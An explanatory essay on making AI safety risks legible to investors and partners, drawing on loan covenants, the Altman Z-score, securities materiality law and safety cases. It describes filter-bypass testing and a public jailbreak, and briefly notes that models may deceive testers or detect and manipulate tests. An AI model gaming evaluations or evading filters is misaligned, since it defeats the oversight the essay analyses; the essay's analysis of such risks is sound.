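# Making AI safety concerns as clear to investors and partners as financial results

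## Why financial trouble is easier to show than a safety problem

AI safety disclosure means telling people outside an AI company how dangerous its models may be and how well the company controls them. It mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at models no more than a year behind the best. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several others have each published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Investors read these documents, and so do partners, the cloud providers, large customers, lenders and insurers whose fortunes depend on a developer's. These readers know how to judge a company from its accounts, but find it much harder to judge one from its safety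 documents.

When a borrower's quarterly report shows that its debt has passed the limit in the loan agreement, a bank officer knows what has happened, what the contract allows and what banks usually do about it. But when a senior researcher tells a director of a frontier AI developer that the company's new model "seems unsafe", the director learns only that someone competent is worried, not what is wrong or what to do about it.

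The bank officer's limit is a covenant, a condition that a borrower must keep to avoid default. Breaking one gives the lender the same rights as a missed payment, including the right to demand the whole loan back. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) found that nearly 40% of US public firms broke a covenant at some point between 1996 and 2008. Lenders waive the breach and bargain over the terms, and rarely call in the loan. When Digital Generation Systems reported that it had failed its debt-level test on 30 September 2005, its lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised the interest margin by one percentage point and halved the capital spending they would allow. The two sides did not have to argue over whether something was wrong, even though the company was not close to bankruptcy and its cash flows were very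 strong the following year.

A director who hears from a researcher that a model is unsafe has no line in the accounts to show investors. "Unsafe" might mean that the model would help a novice make a pathogen, that it deceives its testers, or only that the researcher distrusts the tests. The word also leaves unclear how bad the problem is, compared with what, and what would change the researcher's mind. If the director passes the worry on as it stands, an investor receives one person's judgment of another person's judgment. OpenAI's investors were in roughly this position in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive on grounds the investors could not check.

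### What makes accounts readable

Debt and earnings are both amounts of money, so a lender can divide one by the other and compare the ratio with last year's or a competitor's. Accounting standards define what counts as debt, and loan agreements commonly require the borrower to follow them, as Nini and colleagues note. An outside accountant then examines the annual statements and gives assurance, which is an independent party's stated degree of confidence, short of a guarantee, that a company's claims are correct.

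The law adds a reason not to lie. According to *The Laws That Govern the Securities Industry*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investors who lose money can recover it if they prove that the company's disclosure of important information was incomplete or inaccurate. ("Important" has a legal test behind it, materiality.)

Finally, financial trouble is easier to show because lenders can draw on a long record of companies that failed. They did not always have a usable one. *A fifty-year retrospective on credit risk models* (Altman, 2018) reports that lenders in the 1800s relied mainly on subjective information about a firm's owners, managers and collateral. Rating agencies and some companies began to compare a firm's financial ratios with its own past and its industry only in the early 1900s. An outsider trying to judge a frontier AI developer today seems closer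 to the lender of the 1800s than to the bank officer with the covenant.

### The Z-score, worked through

Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, published the best-known use of that record in 1968. Analysts already looked at financial ratios, but one at a time, and the ratios could conflict. A firm might have poor profits and plenty of cash, leaving a lender unsure which mattered more. Altman (2016), in *Evolution of Bankruptcy Prediction Models*, lists the lack of a "bottom line" among the faults of the older method. His Z-score combines five ratios into a single number, using fixed weights.

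The weights came from past cases. As Altman (2000), in *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies*, describes it, the sample held 33 manufacturers that had filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965, and 33 others, similar in industry and size, that were still in business. Altman took figures from the last annual statements before each bankruptcy, and from the same years for the survivors. A statistical technique, multiple discriminant analysis, then searched for the weighted sum that best separated the two groups. Of 22 candidate ratios, Altman kept the five that did the best job together:

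Z = 1.2X₁ + 1.4X₂ + 3.3X₃ + 0.6X₄ + 1.0X₅

Suppose an invented manufacturer, Corran Castings, has total assets of $200 million. Its working capital (current assets minus current liabilities) is $10 million, and it has kept $20 million of profit over its lifetime. This year it earned $8 million before interest and taxes, on sales of $220 million. The company owes $150 million, and its shares have a market value of $45 million. The table compares Corran with the averages of Altman's two groups.

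| Ratio | What it measures | Failed firms | Surviving firms | Corran | Weight × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁: working capital / total assets | Short-term cushion | −6.1% | 41.4% | 5% | 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.060 |
| X₂: retained earnings / total assets | Profit kept over the firm's life | −62.6% | 35.5% | 10% | 1.4 × 0.10 = 0.140 |
| X₃: earnings before interest and taxes / total assets | Earning power of the assets | −31.8% | 15.4% | 4% | 3.3 × 0.04 = 0.132 |
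| X₄: market value of shares / total liabilities | Room for assets to fall before debts exceed them | 40.1% | 247.7% | 30% | 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.180 |
| X₅: sales / total assets | Sales per dollar of assets | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 × 1.10 = 1.100 |

Corran's total is 1.61. In Altman's sample, the failed firms averaged −0.29 and the survivors 5.02. A cut-off of 2.675 produced the fewest errors in the original tests, but Altman later recommended 1.81, the lower edge of the range in which the formula misclassifies some firms. Corran is below both cut-offs, so a lender would have good reason to ask for a meeting even though the company has missed no payment and makes an operating profit.

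The formula gives a lender a fairly reliable warning of bankruptcy one year ahead, but a weaker one further ahead. Using statements from the year before bankruptcy, it classified 63 of the 66 original firms correctly. That result overstates its accuracy because the weights were derived from the same firms, but the formula also identified 24 of 25 bankrupt firms in a new sample. In three later samples, the last from 1997–1999, it identified between 82% and 94% of failures at the higher cut-off. In the original sample, it identified 72% of failures two years ahead and 48% three years ahead.

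False alarms are the larger weakness. By 1999 more than a fifth of US industrial firms in a standard database scored below 1.81, and most of them were not about to fail. If 3 in 100 firms fail in a year (about the rate Nini and colleagues report for public companies that had kept their covenants), and the lower cut-off catches 84% of those, perhaps one flagged firm in eight is a real case. The score also moves with the stock market. If investors had valued Corran's shares at $100 million instead of $45 million, it would have scored 1.83 and passed, even though nothing in the factory had changed. The average US score rose to almost 10 in 1999, mostly because share prices had risen sharply.

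The formula's original weights are also somewhat dated. *Bankruptcy Prediction and Corporate Governance* (2020), a master's thesis, tested the formula on 60 US-listed firms from the years after the financial crisis and found it still valid, but weights fitted to the newer period predicted better. The score is still useful because a lender can find out how often it errs, in which direction and how many years ahead, which nobody can do for a researcher's sense that a model seems unsafe.

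### Why no such score exists for catastrophic AI harm

Altman could start from 33 bankruptcies, each with a court filing and a date. There is no comparable list of catastrophic AI harms, such as a model helping someone kill on a mass scale or escaping human control, so a score's weights can't be estimated the same way. Smaller incidents are plentiful. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and some were as minor as invented citations in a textbook. Such records are worth keeping because safety engineers treat near-misses as early warnings. But a score fitted to small incidents would predict small incidents, and no one knows whether catastrophes have the same causes.

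AI safety also has no agreed unit of measurement. Organisations differ on what counts as a dangerous capability or an acceptable level of risk, and Brundage and colleagues observe that the criteria for passing a test often go unstated. Even in a well-run test, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Companies have faced the lack of a common unit before in ESG reporting, where they disclose environmental, social and governance matters that investors then rate. Carbon emissions can be added up in tonnes, but there is no universally accepted unit for the treatment of workers.

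Safety findings can also go out of date much faster than financial measures. Weights for predicting bankruptcy, derived from firms that failed between 1946 and 1965, still worked at the end of the century. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a sound audit finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it. In some cases, the model has changed while evaluators were still testing it.

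Evidence of a safety problem is also held inside the company. Edward Altman worked from annual reports and Moody's industrial manuals, which any outsider could consult, but most outside evaluators of frontier models get only the access of an ordinary user. The few who get more usually work under confidential contracts and have a few weeks at most, sometimes only days. Kahn (2026) writes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that consumers, businesses and governments "simply have to trust" what developers report about their own tests.

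Some of these obstacles are easier to remove than others. Laws or contracts could give investors and partners access to the evidence, and the industry could agree on units of measurement. More frequent testing would partly address the speed at which AI systems change, but it would cost more. The shortage of past catastrophes is harder to fix, because more data would require more catastrophes. A score that predicts AI catastrophe as the Z-score predicts bankruptcy therefore looks out of reach for the foreseeable future.

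A covenant may be possible, however. Digital Generation Systems and its lender agreed in advance on a limit, how to calculate it, and what would happen if the company missed it. The limit was not a forecast of bankruptcy. A developer and its investors could agree on a safety limit in the same way, even with no past disasters to learn from, but they would be partly guessing at the number. Lenders know from experience roughly how much debt is too much. Without similar experience, a safety limit could be far too loose or too tight for years before anyone noticed.

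### How financial reporting came to be trusted

Readable financial accounts are fairly recent, and people built the system behind them piece by piece, usually after something had gone wrong. Modern auditing grew up in the 19th century alongside foreign investment in American railways. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Securities and Exchange Commission* recounts that the US federal government still left the securities market largely alone in the 1920s, when fraud and reckless lending were common. The crash of 1929 led Congress to pass the Securities Act of 1933, which required most companies selling securities to the public to register them and supply financial statements certified by independent accountants. A second act, in 1934, created the SEC and allowed it to require regular reports. American accountants began issuing formal standards in the late 1930s, and the current standard-setter,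 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, dates from 1973.

All of this was in place when Enron, an energy trader, collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning slightly more from advising Enron ($27 million) than from auditing it ($25 million), according to Brundage and colleagues. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors.

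PCAOB inspectors still find audits in which the firm gathered too little evidence to support its opinion. At the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with this fault fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, when individual firms ranged from 5% to 13% (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). Such a finding does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong (Center for Audit Quality, *PCAOB Inspection Reports*), and the inspected audits may not represent the rest.

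*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a sceptical post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that the inspectors relaxed rather than that the auditors improved. If earlier progress had continued in a straight line, the rate would have been 14% to 17%, and the odds that chance explains the drop to 8% are about 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would have abolished the board, though the Senate removed that provision. The post calls its explanation speculative, because the law keeps the inspection process confidential. Some evidence against it is that the same board found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog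 Says* (2026). More than ninety years after the first securities act, outsiders still cannot be sure what a large improvement in the main public measure of audit quality means. Anyone who hopes to copy financial reporting for AI safety should expect similar doubt.

### Who needs to know, and what each must decide

Shareholders decide whether to buy, hold or sell, at what price, and how to vote. A safety problem matters to them when it leads to lost sales, lawsuits or regulation, and they may accept considerable risk for the gains. Kahn, writing before Anthropic filed its prospectus, pointed out that going public also gives the company more to lose, because shareholders could sue if it had hired no one to audit its models and an accident then sank the share price.

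Lenders don't share in the upside. They decide whether to lend, at what rate and with which covenants, and they mostly want to know whether an accident could stop the developer from paying. Insurers decide whether to cover a developer, or a business that uses its models, and what to charge or exclude. They need to know roughly how often losses occur and how large they get, but that information isn't available for catastrophic risks. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related harm altogether. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help, as they did in early cyber insurance, which struggled until standardised security assessments gave insurers enough data. The comparison is reasonable, although cyber insurers also had a steady supply of breaches to learn from. Brundage also founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI audits, and one of its donors is an AI insurance company.

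A cloud partner has to decide how much computing capacity to commit to a developer, often years ahead, and whether to resell the developer's models to its own customers. If a safety failure takes a model off the market, the partner may have idle machines and many customer complaints.

Large customers have to decide which tasks to give a model and consider how hard it would be to switch to another. They want to know that the version they bought works as promised and has no serious hidden risks, so a report on last year's model is of little use. They also worry about liability, because courts and regulators have not settled what counts as careful use of a frontier model. A customer that deploys one in good faith today could later be found negligent.

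## Turning a safety worry into a claim that can be checked

A researcher who thinks a new model "seems unsafe" can make the worry almost as definite as a loan covenant by turning it into a safety claim, a statement about the model that evidence could show to be false. The researcher names the harm and who would suffer it, states the claim, and says what evidence would refute it. The researcher then gives a probability or range, with its basis, and a threshold at which the company promises to take a particular action. Finally, the researcher says who decides and by when.

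### One worry, before and after

Suppose a researcher at Tarn Labs, a fictional AI developer, writes to a director that the new model, Tarn-4, "may help novices do serious biological harm". That claim is almost impossible to disprove, because "may" fits any outcome and "help" could mean anything from explaining a textbook to designing a virus.

To do better, the researcher needs a measure of what novices can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no protocols. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Three core tasks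 (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) stood in for the work of building a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) finished all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) linked such results to the danger to the public. It asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records how likely humans were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when respondents imagined a later trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it.

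With this evidence, the researcher can rewrite the memo.

| Step | Weak wording | Improved wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, and who suffers it | "Serious biological harm" | An outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Nearly all the victims would have no connection with Tarn. |
| Claim | "May help novices" | With its safeguards off, Tarn-4 enables at least 25% of novices to finish the three core tasks in eight weeks, against about 5% with the internet alone. |
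| Refuting evidence | None | A trial of the same design, with about 77 novices in each group, in which the top of the 95% range for the Tarn-4 group is below 25%. |
| Probability and basis | "A real risk" | If the claim is true, the chance of such an outbreak in a year rises from about 0.3% to 0.7%. These are median forecasts from Parry and colleagues, whose respondents disagreed widely. |
| Threshold and action | "We should be careful" | Unless the trial refutes the claim, Tarn-4 goes on sale with almost all biology queries blocked. |
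| Who decides, and by when | "Leadership should look at this" | The head of safety decides by 1 March, two weeks before launch. Only the board can overrule the decision, and it must give written reasons. |

The new claim could fail, and for the models of mid-2025 it would have. Four of 77 novices succeeded, so the true rate is unlikely to be above about 13%, well below 25%. Twelve successes would not have ruled the claim out. A more modest claim, such as that AI doubles a novice's chances, is harder to settle. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62, so doubling remains possible. A trial that a company can afford will refute only claims of fairly large effects and may miss smaller ones. This trial probably did miss some help, since a larger share of novices with AI than without it got through 21 of the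 22 steps the researchers tracked.

An eight-week trial is also slow for a company that releases a new model every few months, and the models of 2025 are already well behind the best. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a quicker approach, in which 57 novices answered biology questions or did coding tasks on a computer. Such tests can give an early warning, but Hong and colleagues caution that a model's high scores on them may not carry over to laboratory work. Tarn's memo deals with the delay by making the block the default, so the company has to run the trial to lift the block.

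The probability is the least certain part of the memo. The middle half of the first forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Most respondents had also misjudged the trial, with a median guess that 27% of the novices with AI would succeed. Other estimates are higher. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several specific abilities. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only lone attackers. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan attacks, the yearly risk might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The increase would mean about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion. These figures rest on different assumptions about attackers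 and their abilities, so an investor given only "0.7%" should ask for the assumptions and the range.

Real thresholds tend to be vaguer than Tarn's. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models above this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a named set of protections, including filters and limits on who can bypass them. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and a report is due every three to six months. The policy specifies the action, the people and the timetable, but it doesn't quantify "significantly", and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has reached the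 threshold. The company has acted without waiting for proof. It treats its Mythos 5 model as having reached the threshold, and according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

A company can also change a threshold. Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a partner who relies on a threshold should write its version and date into the contract so that the developer can't satisfy the promise by rewording it.

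### Safety cases

Tarn's memo covers one capability. Before selling Tarn-4, the company has to defend the broader claim that the model is safe enough to put on the market with its filters on. The fullest form of such a claim is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to a conclusion about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: the argument, the evidence, the objective and the scope. The objective has to be an outcome, so "we ran the best available tests" would not qualify. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds.

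For Tarn-4, the argument might rest on four premises: the filters catch nearly all dangerous requests, users can't reliably get around them, thieves can't steal the model and remove the filters, and nobody can reach the model without going through the filters. Each premise needs its own evidence and a reason to think that evidence is enough. Listing the premises makes it easier to notice one that nobody has checked.

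Anthropic overlooked something close to the last of these. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, published during this period, did not consider the platforms. A later search found no clearly concerning misuse, but in August the company raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but without numbers a reader can't tell whether the estimate went up by half or a hundredfold.

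*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and criticises AI researchers for adopting the name without much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. AI developers mostly make the case after testing a finished model, arguing that they found nothing too serious. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development rather than because they didn't crash in tests. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes paperwork that confirms what the company had already decided.

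Much of this criticism seems right, though AI developers have a harder job than aircraft engineers. They train a model instead of assembling it from parts they understand, so they can point to fewer design decisions and must rely more on tests. Some AI safety researchers doubt the format altogether. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks writing such cases harms developers' reasoning and would rather they concentrated on collecting evidence.

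Critics can check even a weak safety case. Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that argument in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion, and listed significant problems with the report's reasoning. The risk may still be very low, but investors now know that the published argument doesn't establish this, which they could not have learned from a bare assurance.

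### When a safety claim is material

A developer that sells shares has to decide which of these claims its investors need to hear. US law uses the test of materiality, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five nominees on its board, which then asked shareholders to approve a sale of the whole company to National. A shareholder sued, saying the proxy statement (the document that asks for shareholders' votes) had left out facts about National's control. The appeals court had called a fact material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court set a stricter test, under which it must be substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder *would* give the fact weight when voting. The fact need not have changed the vote, as long as a reasonable investor would have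 seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The law firm Bracewell's *Materiality in Review* (2024) quotes one reason for the stricter wording, that a very low standard could make companies liable for insignificant omissions.

That test is fairly easy to apply to something that has already happened, but most safety problems may never happen. The U.S. Supreme Court considered uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who sold in the meantime sued. The company argued that talks did not matter to investors until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The Court disagreed and weighed the probability of the event against its magnitude. It cited an earlier case in which merger talks were material even though a merger was not yet probable.

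A safety accident can therefore be material even if it is unlikely. If a developer has a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would wipe out its entire value, the expected yearly loss is 1% of that value. A 30% yearly chance of a fine worth 0.1% of its value gives an expected loss of only 0.03%. Multiplying probability by loss helps rank risks, but it doesn't set a cut-off for materiality. In *Basic*, the Court quoted an advisory committee's view that materiality can't be reduced to a numerical formula, and *The "Reasonable Investor" of Federal Securities Law* (2017) recounts that SEC staff rejected a purely quantitative approach in 1999.

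A company also can't ignore incidents just because there are few of them. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* describes a case against Matrixx, which had received reports of harmful reactions to its main product. The defendants argued that such reports mattered only if they were statistically significant, but the Court unanimously disagreed. By analogy, an AI developer with three serious incidents on file would be unwise to leave them out just because three is a small sample.

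A company does not have to disclose a fact just because it is material. The Court noted in *Basic* that silence is not misleading under the main anti-fraud rule unless the company has a duty to disclose. Those duties come mostly from the rules on prospectuses and regular filings, so a developer whose shares the public can't buy has far fewer of them.

### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

The legal test concerns what matters to an investor, which can be a small part of the harm from a very large accident. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion runs a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would cost other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. Shareholders can expect to lose at most $1 billion a year, because limited liability caps their losses at the firm's value. Other people bear the rest, at least $9 billion a year.

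Now suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of the accident and cost $2 billion a year. It would prevent $5 billion a year of expected harm to others, but save the shareholders at most $500 million. Shareholders who cared only about their return on this firm would vote against it, and full disclosure would only help them see that it would cost them more than it saved them.

The example slightly exaggerates the gap. A pension fund that owns shares in most large companies would bear part of the $1 trillion through its other holdings, so it has more reason to want the safeguard. Compulsory insurance could also shift some of the uncovered cost back to the firm. But neither is likely to close a gap this large.

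Under what accountants call single materiality, a company reports what may harm the company itself, so the firm in the example would report a danger worth up to $1 billion a year to its owners. Under double materiality, a company also reports the harm it may do to others, so the firm would report the full $10 billion.

Single materiality has the advantage of serving a specific reader who has a specific decision to make. Courts have applied it for decades, investors can sue when a company gets it wrong, and the result is usually expressed in money. A company that tries to report all its effects on everyone has to choose among thousands of them, and may give readers more detail than they can use. The Supreme Court had that danger in mind when it set the materiality test in *TSC*.

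Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, makes the opposite case. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) observes that the prospectus covers catastrophe and job losses as possible risks to Anthropic, but doesn't count the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. The article proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and suggests that some of that harm will eventually reach shareholders. The statement would draw partly on Chakravorti's own register of AI harms, which includes a person whom a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged. The article does not tie that case to Anthropic, and one company can hardly answer for the whole technology, so a duty to report would have to apply to the developer's own models.

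Single materiality may be good enough for moderate harms, since lawsuits, fines and lost customers return much of the cost to the company. They can't do that for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds what the company is worth, so the case for double materiality looks much stronger there.

### Why silence is not always bad news

Developers might publish their safety results without being required to, at least when the results are good. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how this could happen. Suppose four developers are worth $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion and $40 billion, depending on how safe their models are. Investors know these values but can't tell which developer is which. If none of them publishes, investors will pay the average, $70 billion, for each. The safest developer can therefore gain $30 billion by publishing its results. The other three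 are then worth $60 billion on average, so the next safest gains $20 billion by publishing too. That leaves an average of $50 billion, so the $60 billion developer also publishes. The last one stays silent, and investors can infer that its results are the worst.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument. It has been influential. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* cites Stephen Ross, who argued in 1979 that because companies have reason to disclose voluntarily, rules requiring disclosure are neither necessary nor desirable. But the argument holds only under several conditions, and AI safety meets them poorly.

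Outsiders must be able to check a developer's safety claims. If an unsafe developer can publish results that look as good as a safe developer's, investors can't use the results to tell the two apart. Customers can rerun some tests themselves, but they could not have discovered that Anthropic's filters were off for contractors, and even METR needed non-public material for its review. Independent audits would therefore help more than longer reports.

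Disclosure must also be cheap. If publishing cost each of the four developers $25 billion, only the safest would still do it. The real cost is surely much smaller, but not trivial. Detailed results on biological weapons could help an attacker or reveal trade secrets, and candid statements can lead to lawsuits. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its own statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A summary that omits the dangerous details avoids some of these problems but is harder to check.

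A frontier developer may not know whether a result will count as good news, because it has several audiences. Proof that a model is excellent at virology might attract a drug company and frighten an insurer. The title *Silence is Safest* refers to companies that are unsure what their audience wants, and a developer that can't tell which of them it is addressing may also prefer to say nothing.

The condition that fails most badly is that everyone must know the company has the information. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye showed what happens when a company may not have it. If the example also included four developers that have never tested their models and can't prove that they haven't, each worth $70 billion on average, the two safest tested developers would still publish. The other two would keep quiet, because investors couldn't tell them from the four with nothing to publish. Investors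 would value each of the six silent developers at the group's average of $63.3 billion, so the least safe tested developer would gain $23.3 billion by staying silent.

When an AI developer says it didn't know about a safety problem, the excuse is believable because it is often true. Anthropic, for example, went eleven months without noticing that its filters were off. A developer can make its silence informative by announcing in advance which tests it will run and when it will publish the results, because it then has to explain any missing result. Anthropic partly does this by promising a report every three to six months. Investors and partners could also ask for a signed list of the tests a developer has completed, even where the results have to stay confidential. The developer could then no longer hide a bad result by claiming it never ran the test.

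## Choosing indicators and knowing how they mislead

An investor with a list of completed tests still has to decide which results to watch from quarter to quarter. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, rates nine developers on 37 indicators, from benchmark scores to the quality of whistleblowing policies. Few investors will follow that many, but the eight candidates below cover most of what an outsider could hope to track.

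Safety engineers separate leading indicators, which change before an accident, from lagging indicators, which count harm afterwards. Investors want leading indicators, but these are harder to trust when there are no past catastrophes to test them against.

### Tests of the model and its filters

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could help an attacker do, or could do by itself. They range from sets of exam questions to threat simulations, which rehearse the main steps of an attack, much as the laboratory trial behind the Tarn-4 memo did. The term "threat simulation" is used in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

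Only a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releases partly by arguing that test results put an upper limit on the danger. A model that answers nearly everything correctly removes that limit. Ordinary benchmarks can become too easy within a few years. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best score on MMLU, a widely used language model exam, was 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and a much stronger model would get almost the same score as GPT-4.1. An investor who sees that a score has stopped rising should ask how much higher it could have gone.

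The easiest way to game these tests is to put little effort into them. Testers have to coax abilities out of a model, so a team that spends a weekend on it will probably report a lower score than one that spends a month. Outsiders can run public tests on the released model, but its filters interfere with the testing. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, suggests that the British government's testers may have had only this shallow access, and warns that users with more time and newer techniques might find dangers the testers missed. Anthropic also accepts that future models may detect and manipulate tests.

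A separate indicator is the share of attacks that get past a company's safety filters. Companies hire testers to attempt these attacks and pay bug bounties to outsiders who report a weakness. Anthropic has set its internal testers the goal of finding more ways around its filters than all its bounty participants combined. That seems a better target than a low attack success rate, which a company can get by choosing weak attackers. A company can also get a low rate by blocking almost everything, so the rate means little without the share of harmless requests that the filters refuse.

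### What 3,000 failed attacks prove

Suppose Tarn Labs reports that testers attacked Tarn-4's filters 3,000 times and never succeeded. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Tarn's 3,000 failed attacks therefore give a bound of 0.1%, which would still allow 10,000 successes in 10 million attempts. To bring the bound down to one success in 10 million, Tarn would need about 30 million failed attacks. "No successful attacks" and "one successful attack" sound very different in a press release,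 but the first is barely stronger evidence, because a single success among the 3,000 would have raised the bound only to about 0.16%.

The calculation assumes that the testers' attempts are independent, equally likely to succeed, and similar to those of real attackers. But attackers learn from their failures and copy one another. If 30 testers made 100 attempts each, and success depends mainly on the tester's skill, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000, and the bound is about 10%. Once someone posts a working method, later attempts may succeed nearly every time. In 2025 Anthropic reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past a prototype of its filters without finding a single method that worked on every forbidden question. It then opened a later version to the public, and someone found such a method in about a week.

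The test can also overstate the risk from public use, because most members of the public are less skilled than hired testers and a developer can ban accounts that keep trying. The bound is best read as a limit on what Tarn may claim from its own test, not as a forecast. Strictly, the count also restarts from zero whenever Tarn changes the model or the filters.

### Injury rates, BP and near misses

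Industry has counted accidents for decades, but the recordable injury rate that American employers report is mostly noise for a single company. The rate is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Suppose a firm's staff work a million hours a year and its underlying rate is 1.0. It should expect five injuries a year, but by luck alone it will record between two and nine in about nine years out of ten. Its published rate could then rise from 0.4 to 1.8 with no change in how safe the work is. Hallowell and colleagues examined 17 years of such data in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021) and found that the rate was 96% to 98% random and had no discernible link with deaths.

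BP's Texas City refinery had a low injury rate before an explosion killed 15 people in March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that relying on this rate had hidden the plant's true condition. Five years later, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP was leasing, killed 11. The rig had gone seven years without an injury serious enough for someone to miss a day's work, and managers were on board that day partly to celebrate the record. Injury rates mostly count falls, strains and cuts. Refineries explode for other reasons, such as faulty instruments and neglected maintenance, so a manager can reduce falls without making an explosion any less likely. A declining count of chatbot mistakes could mislead an AI investor in the same way.

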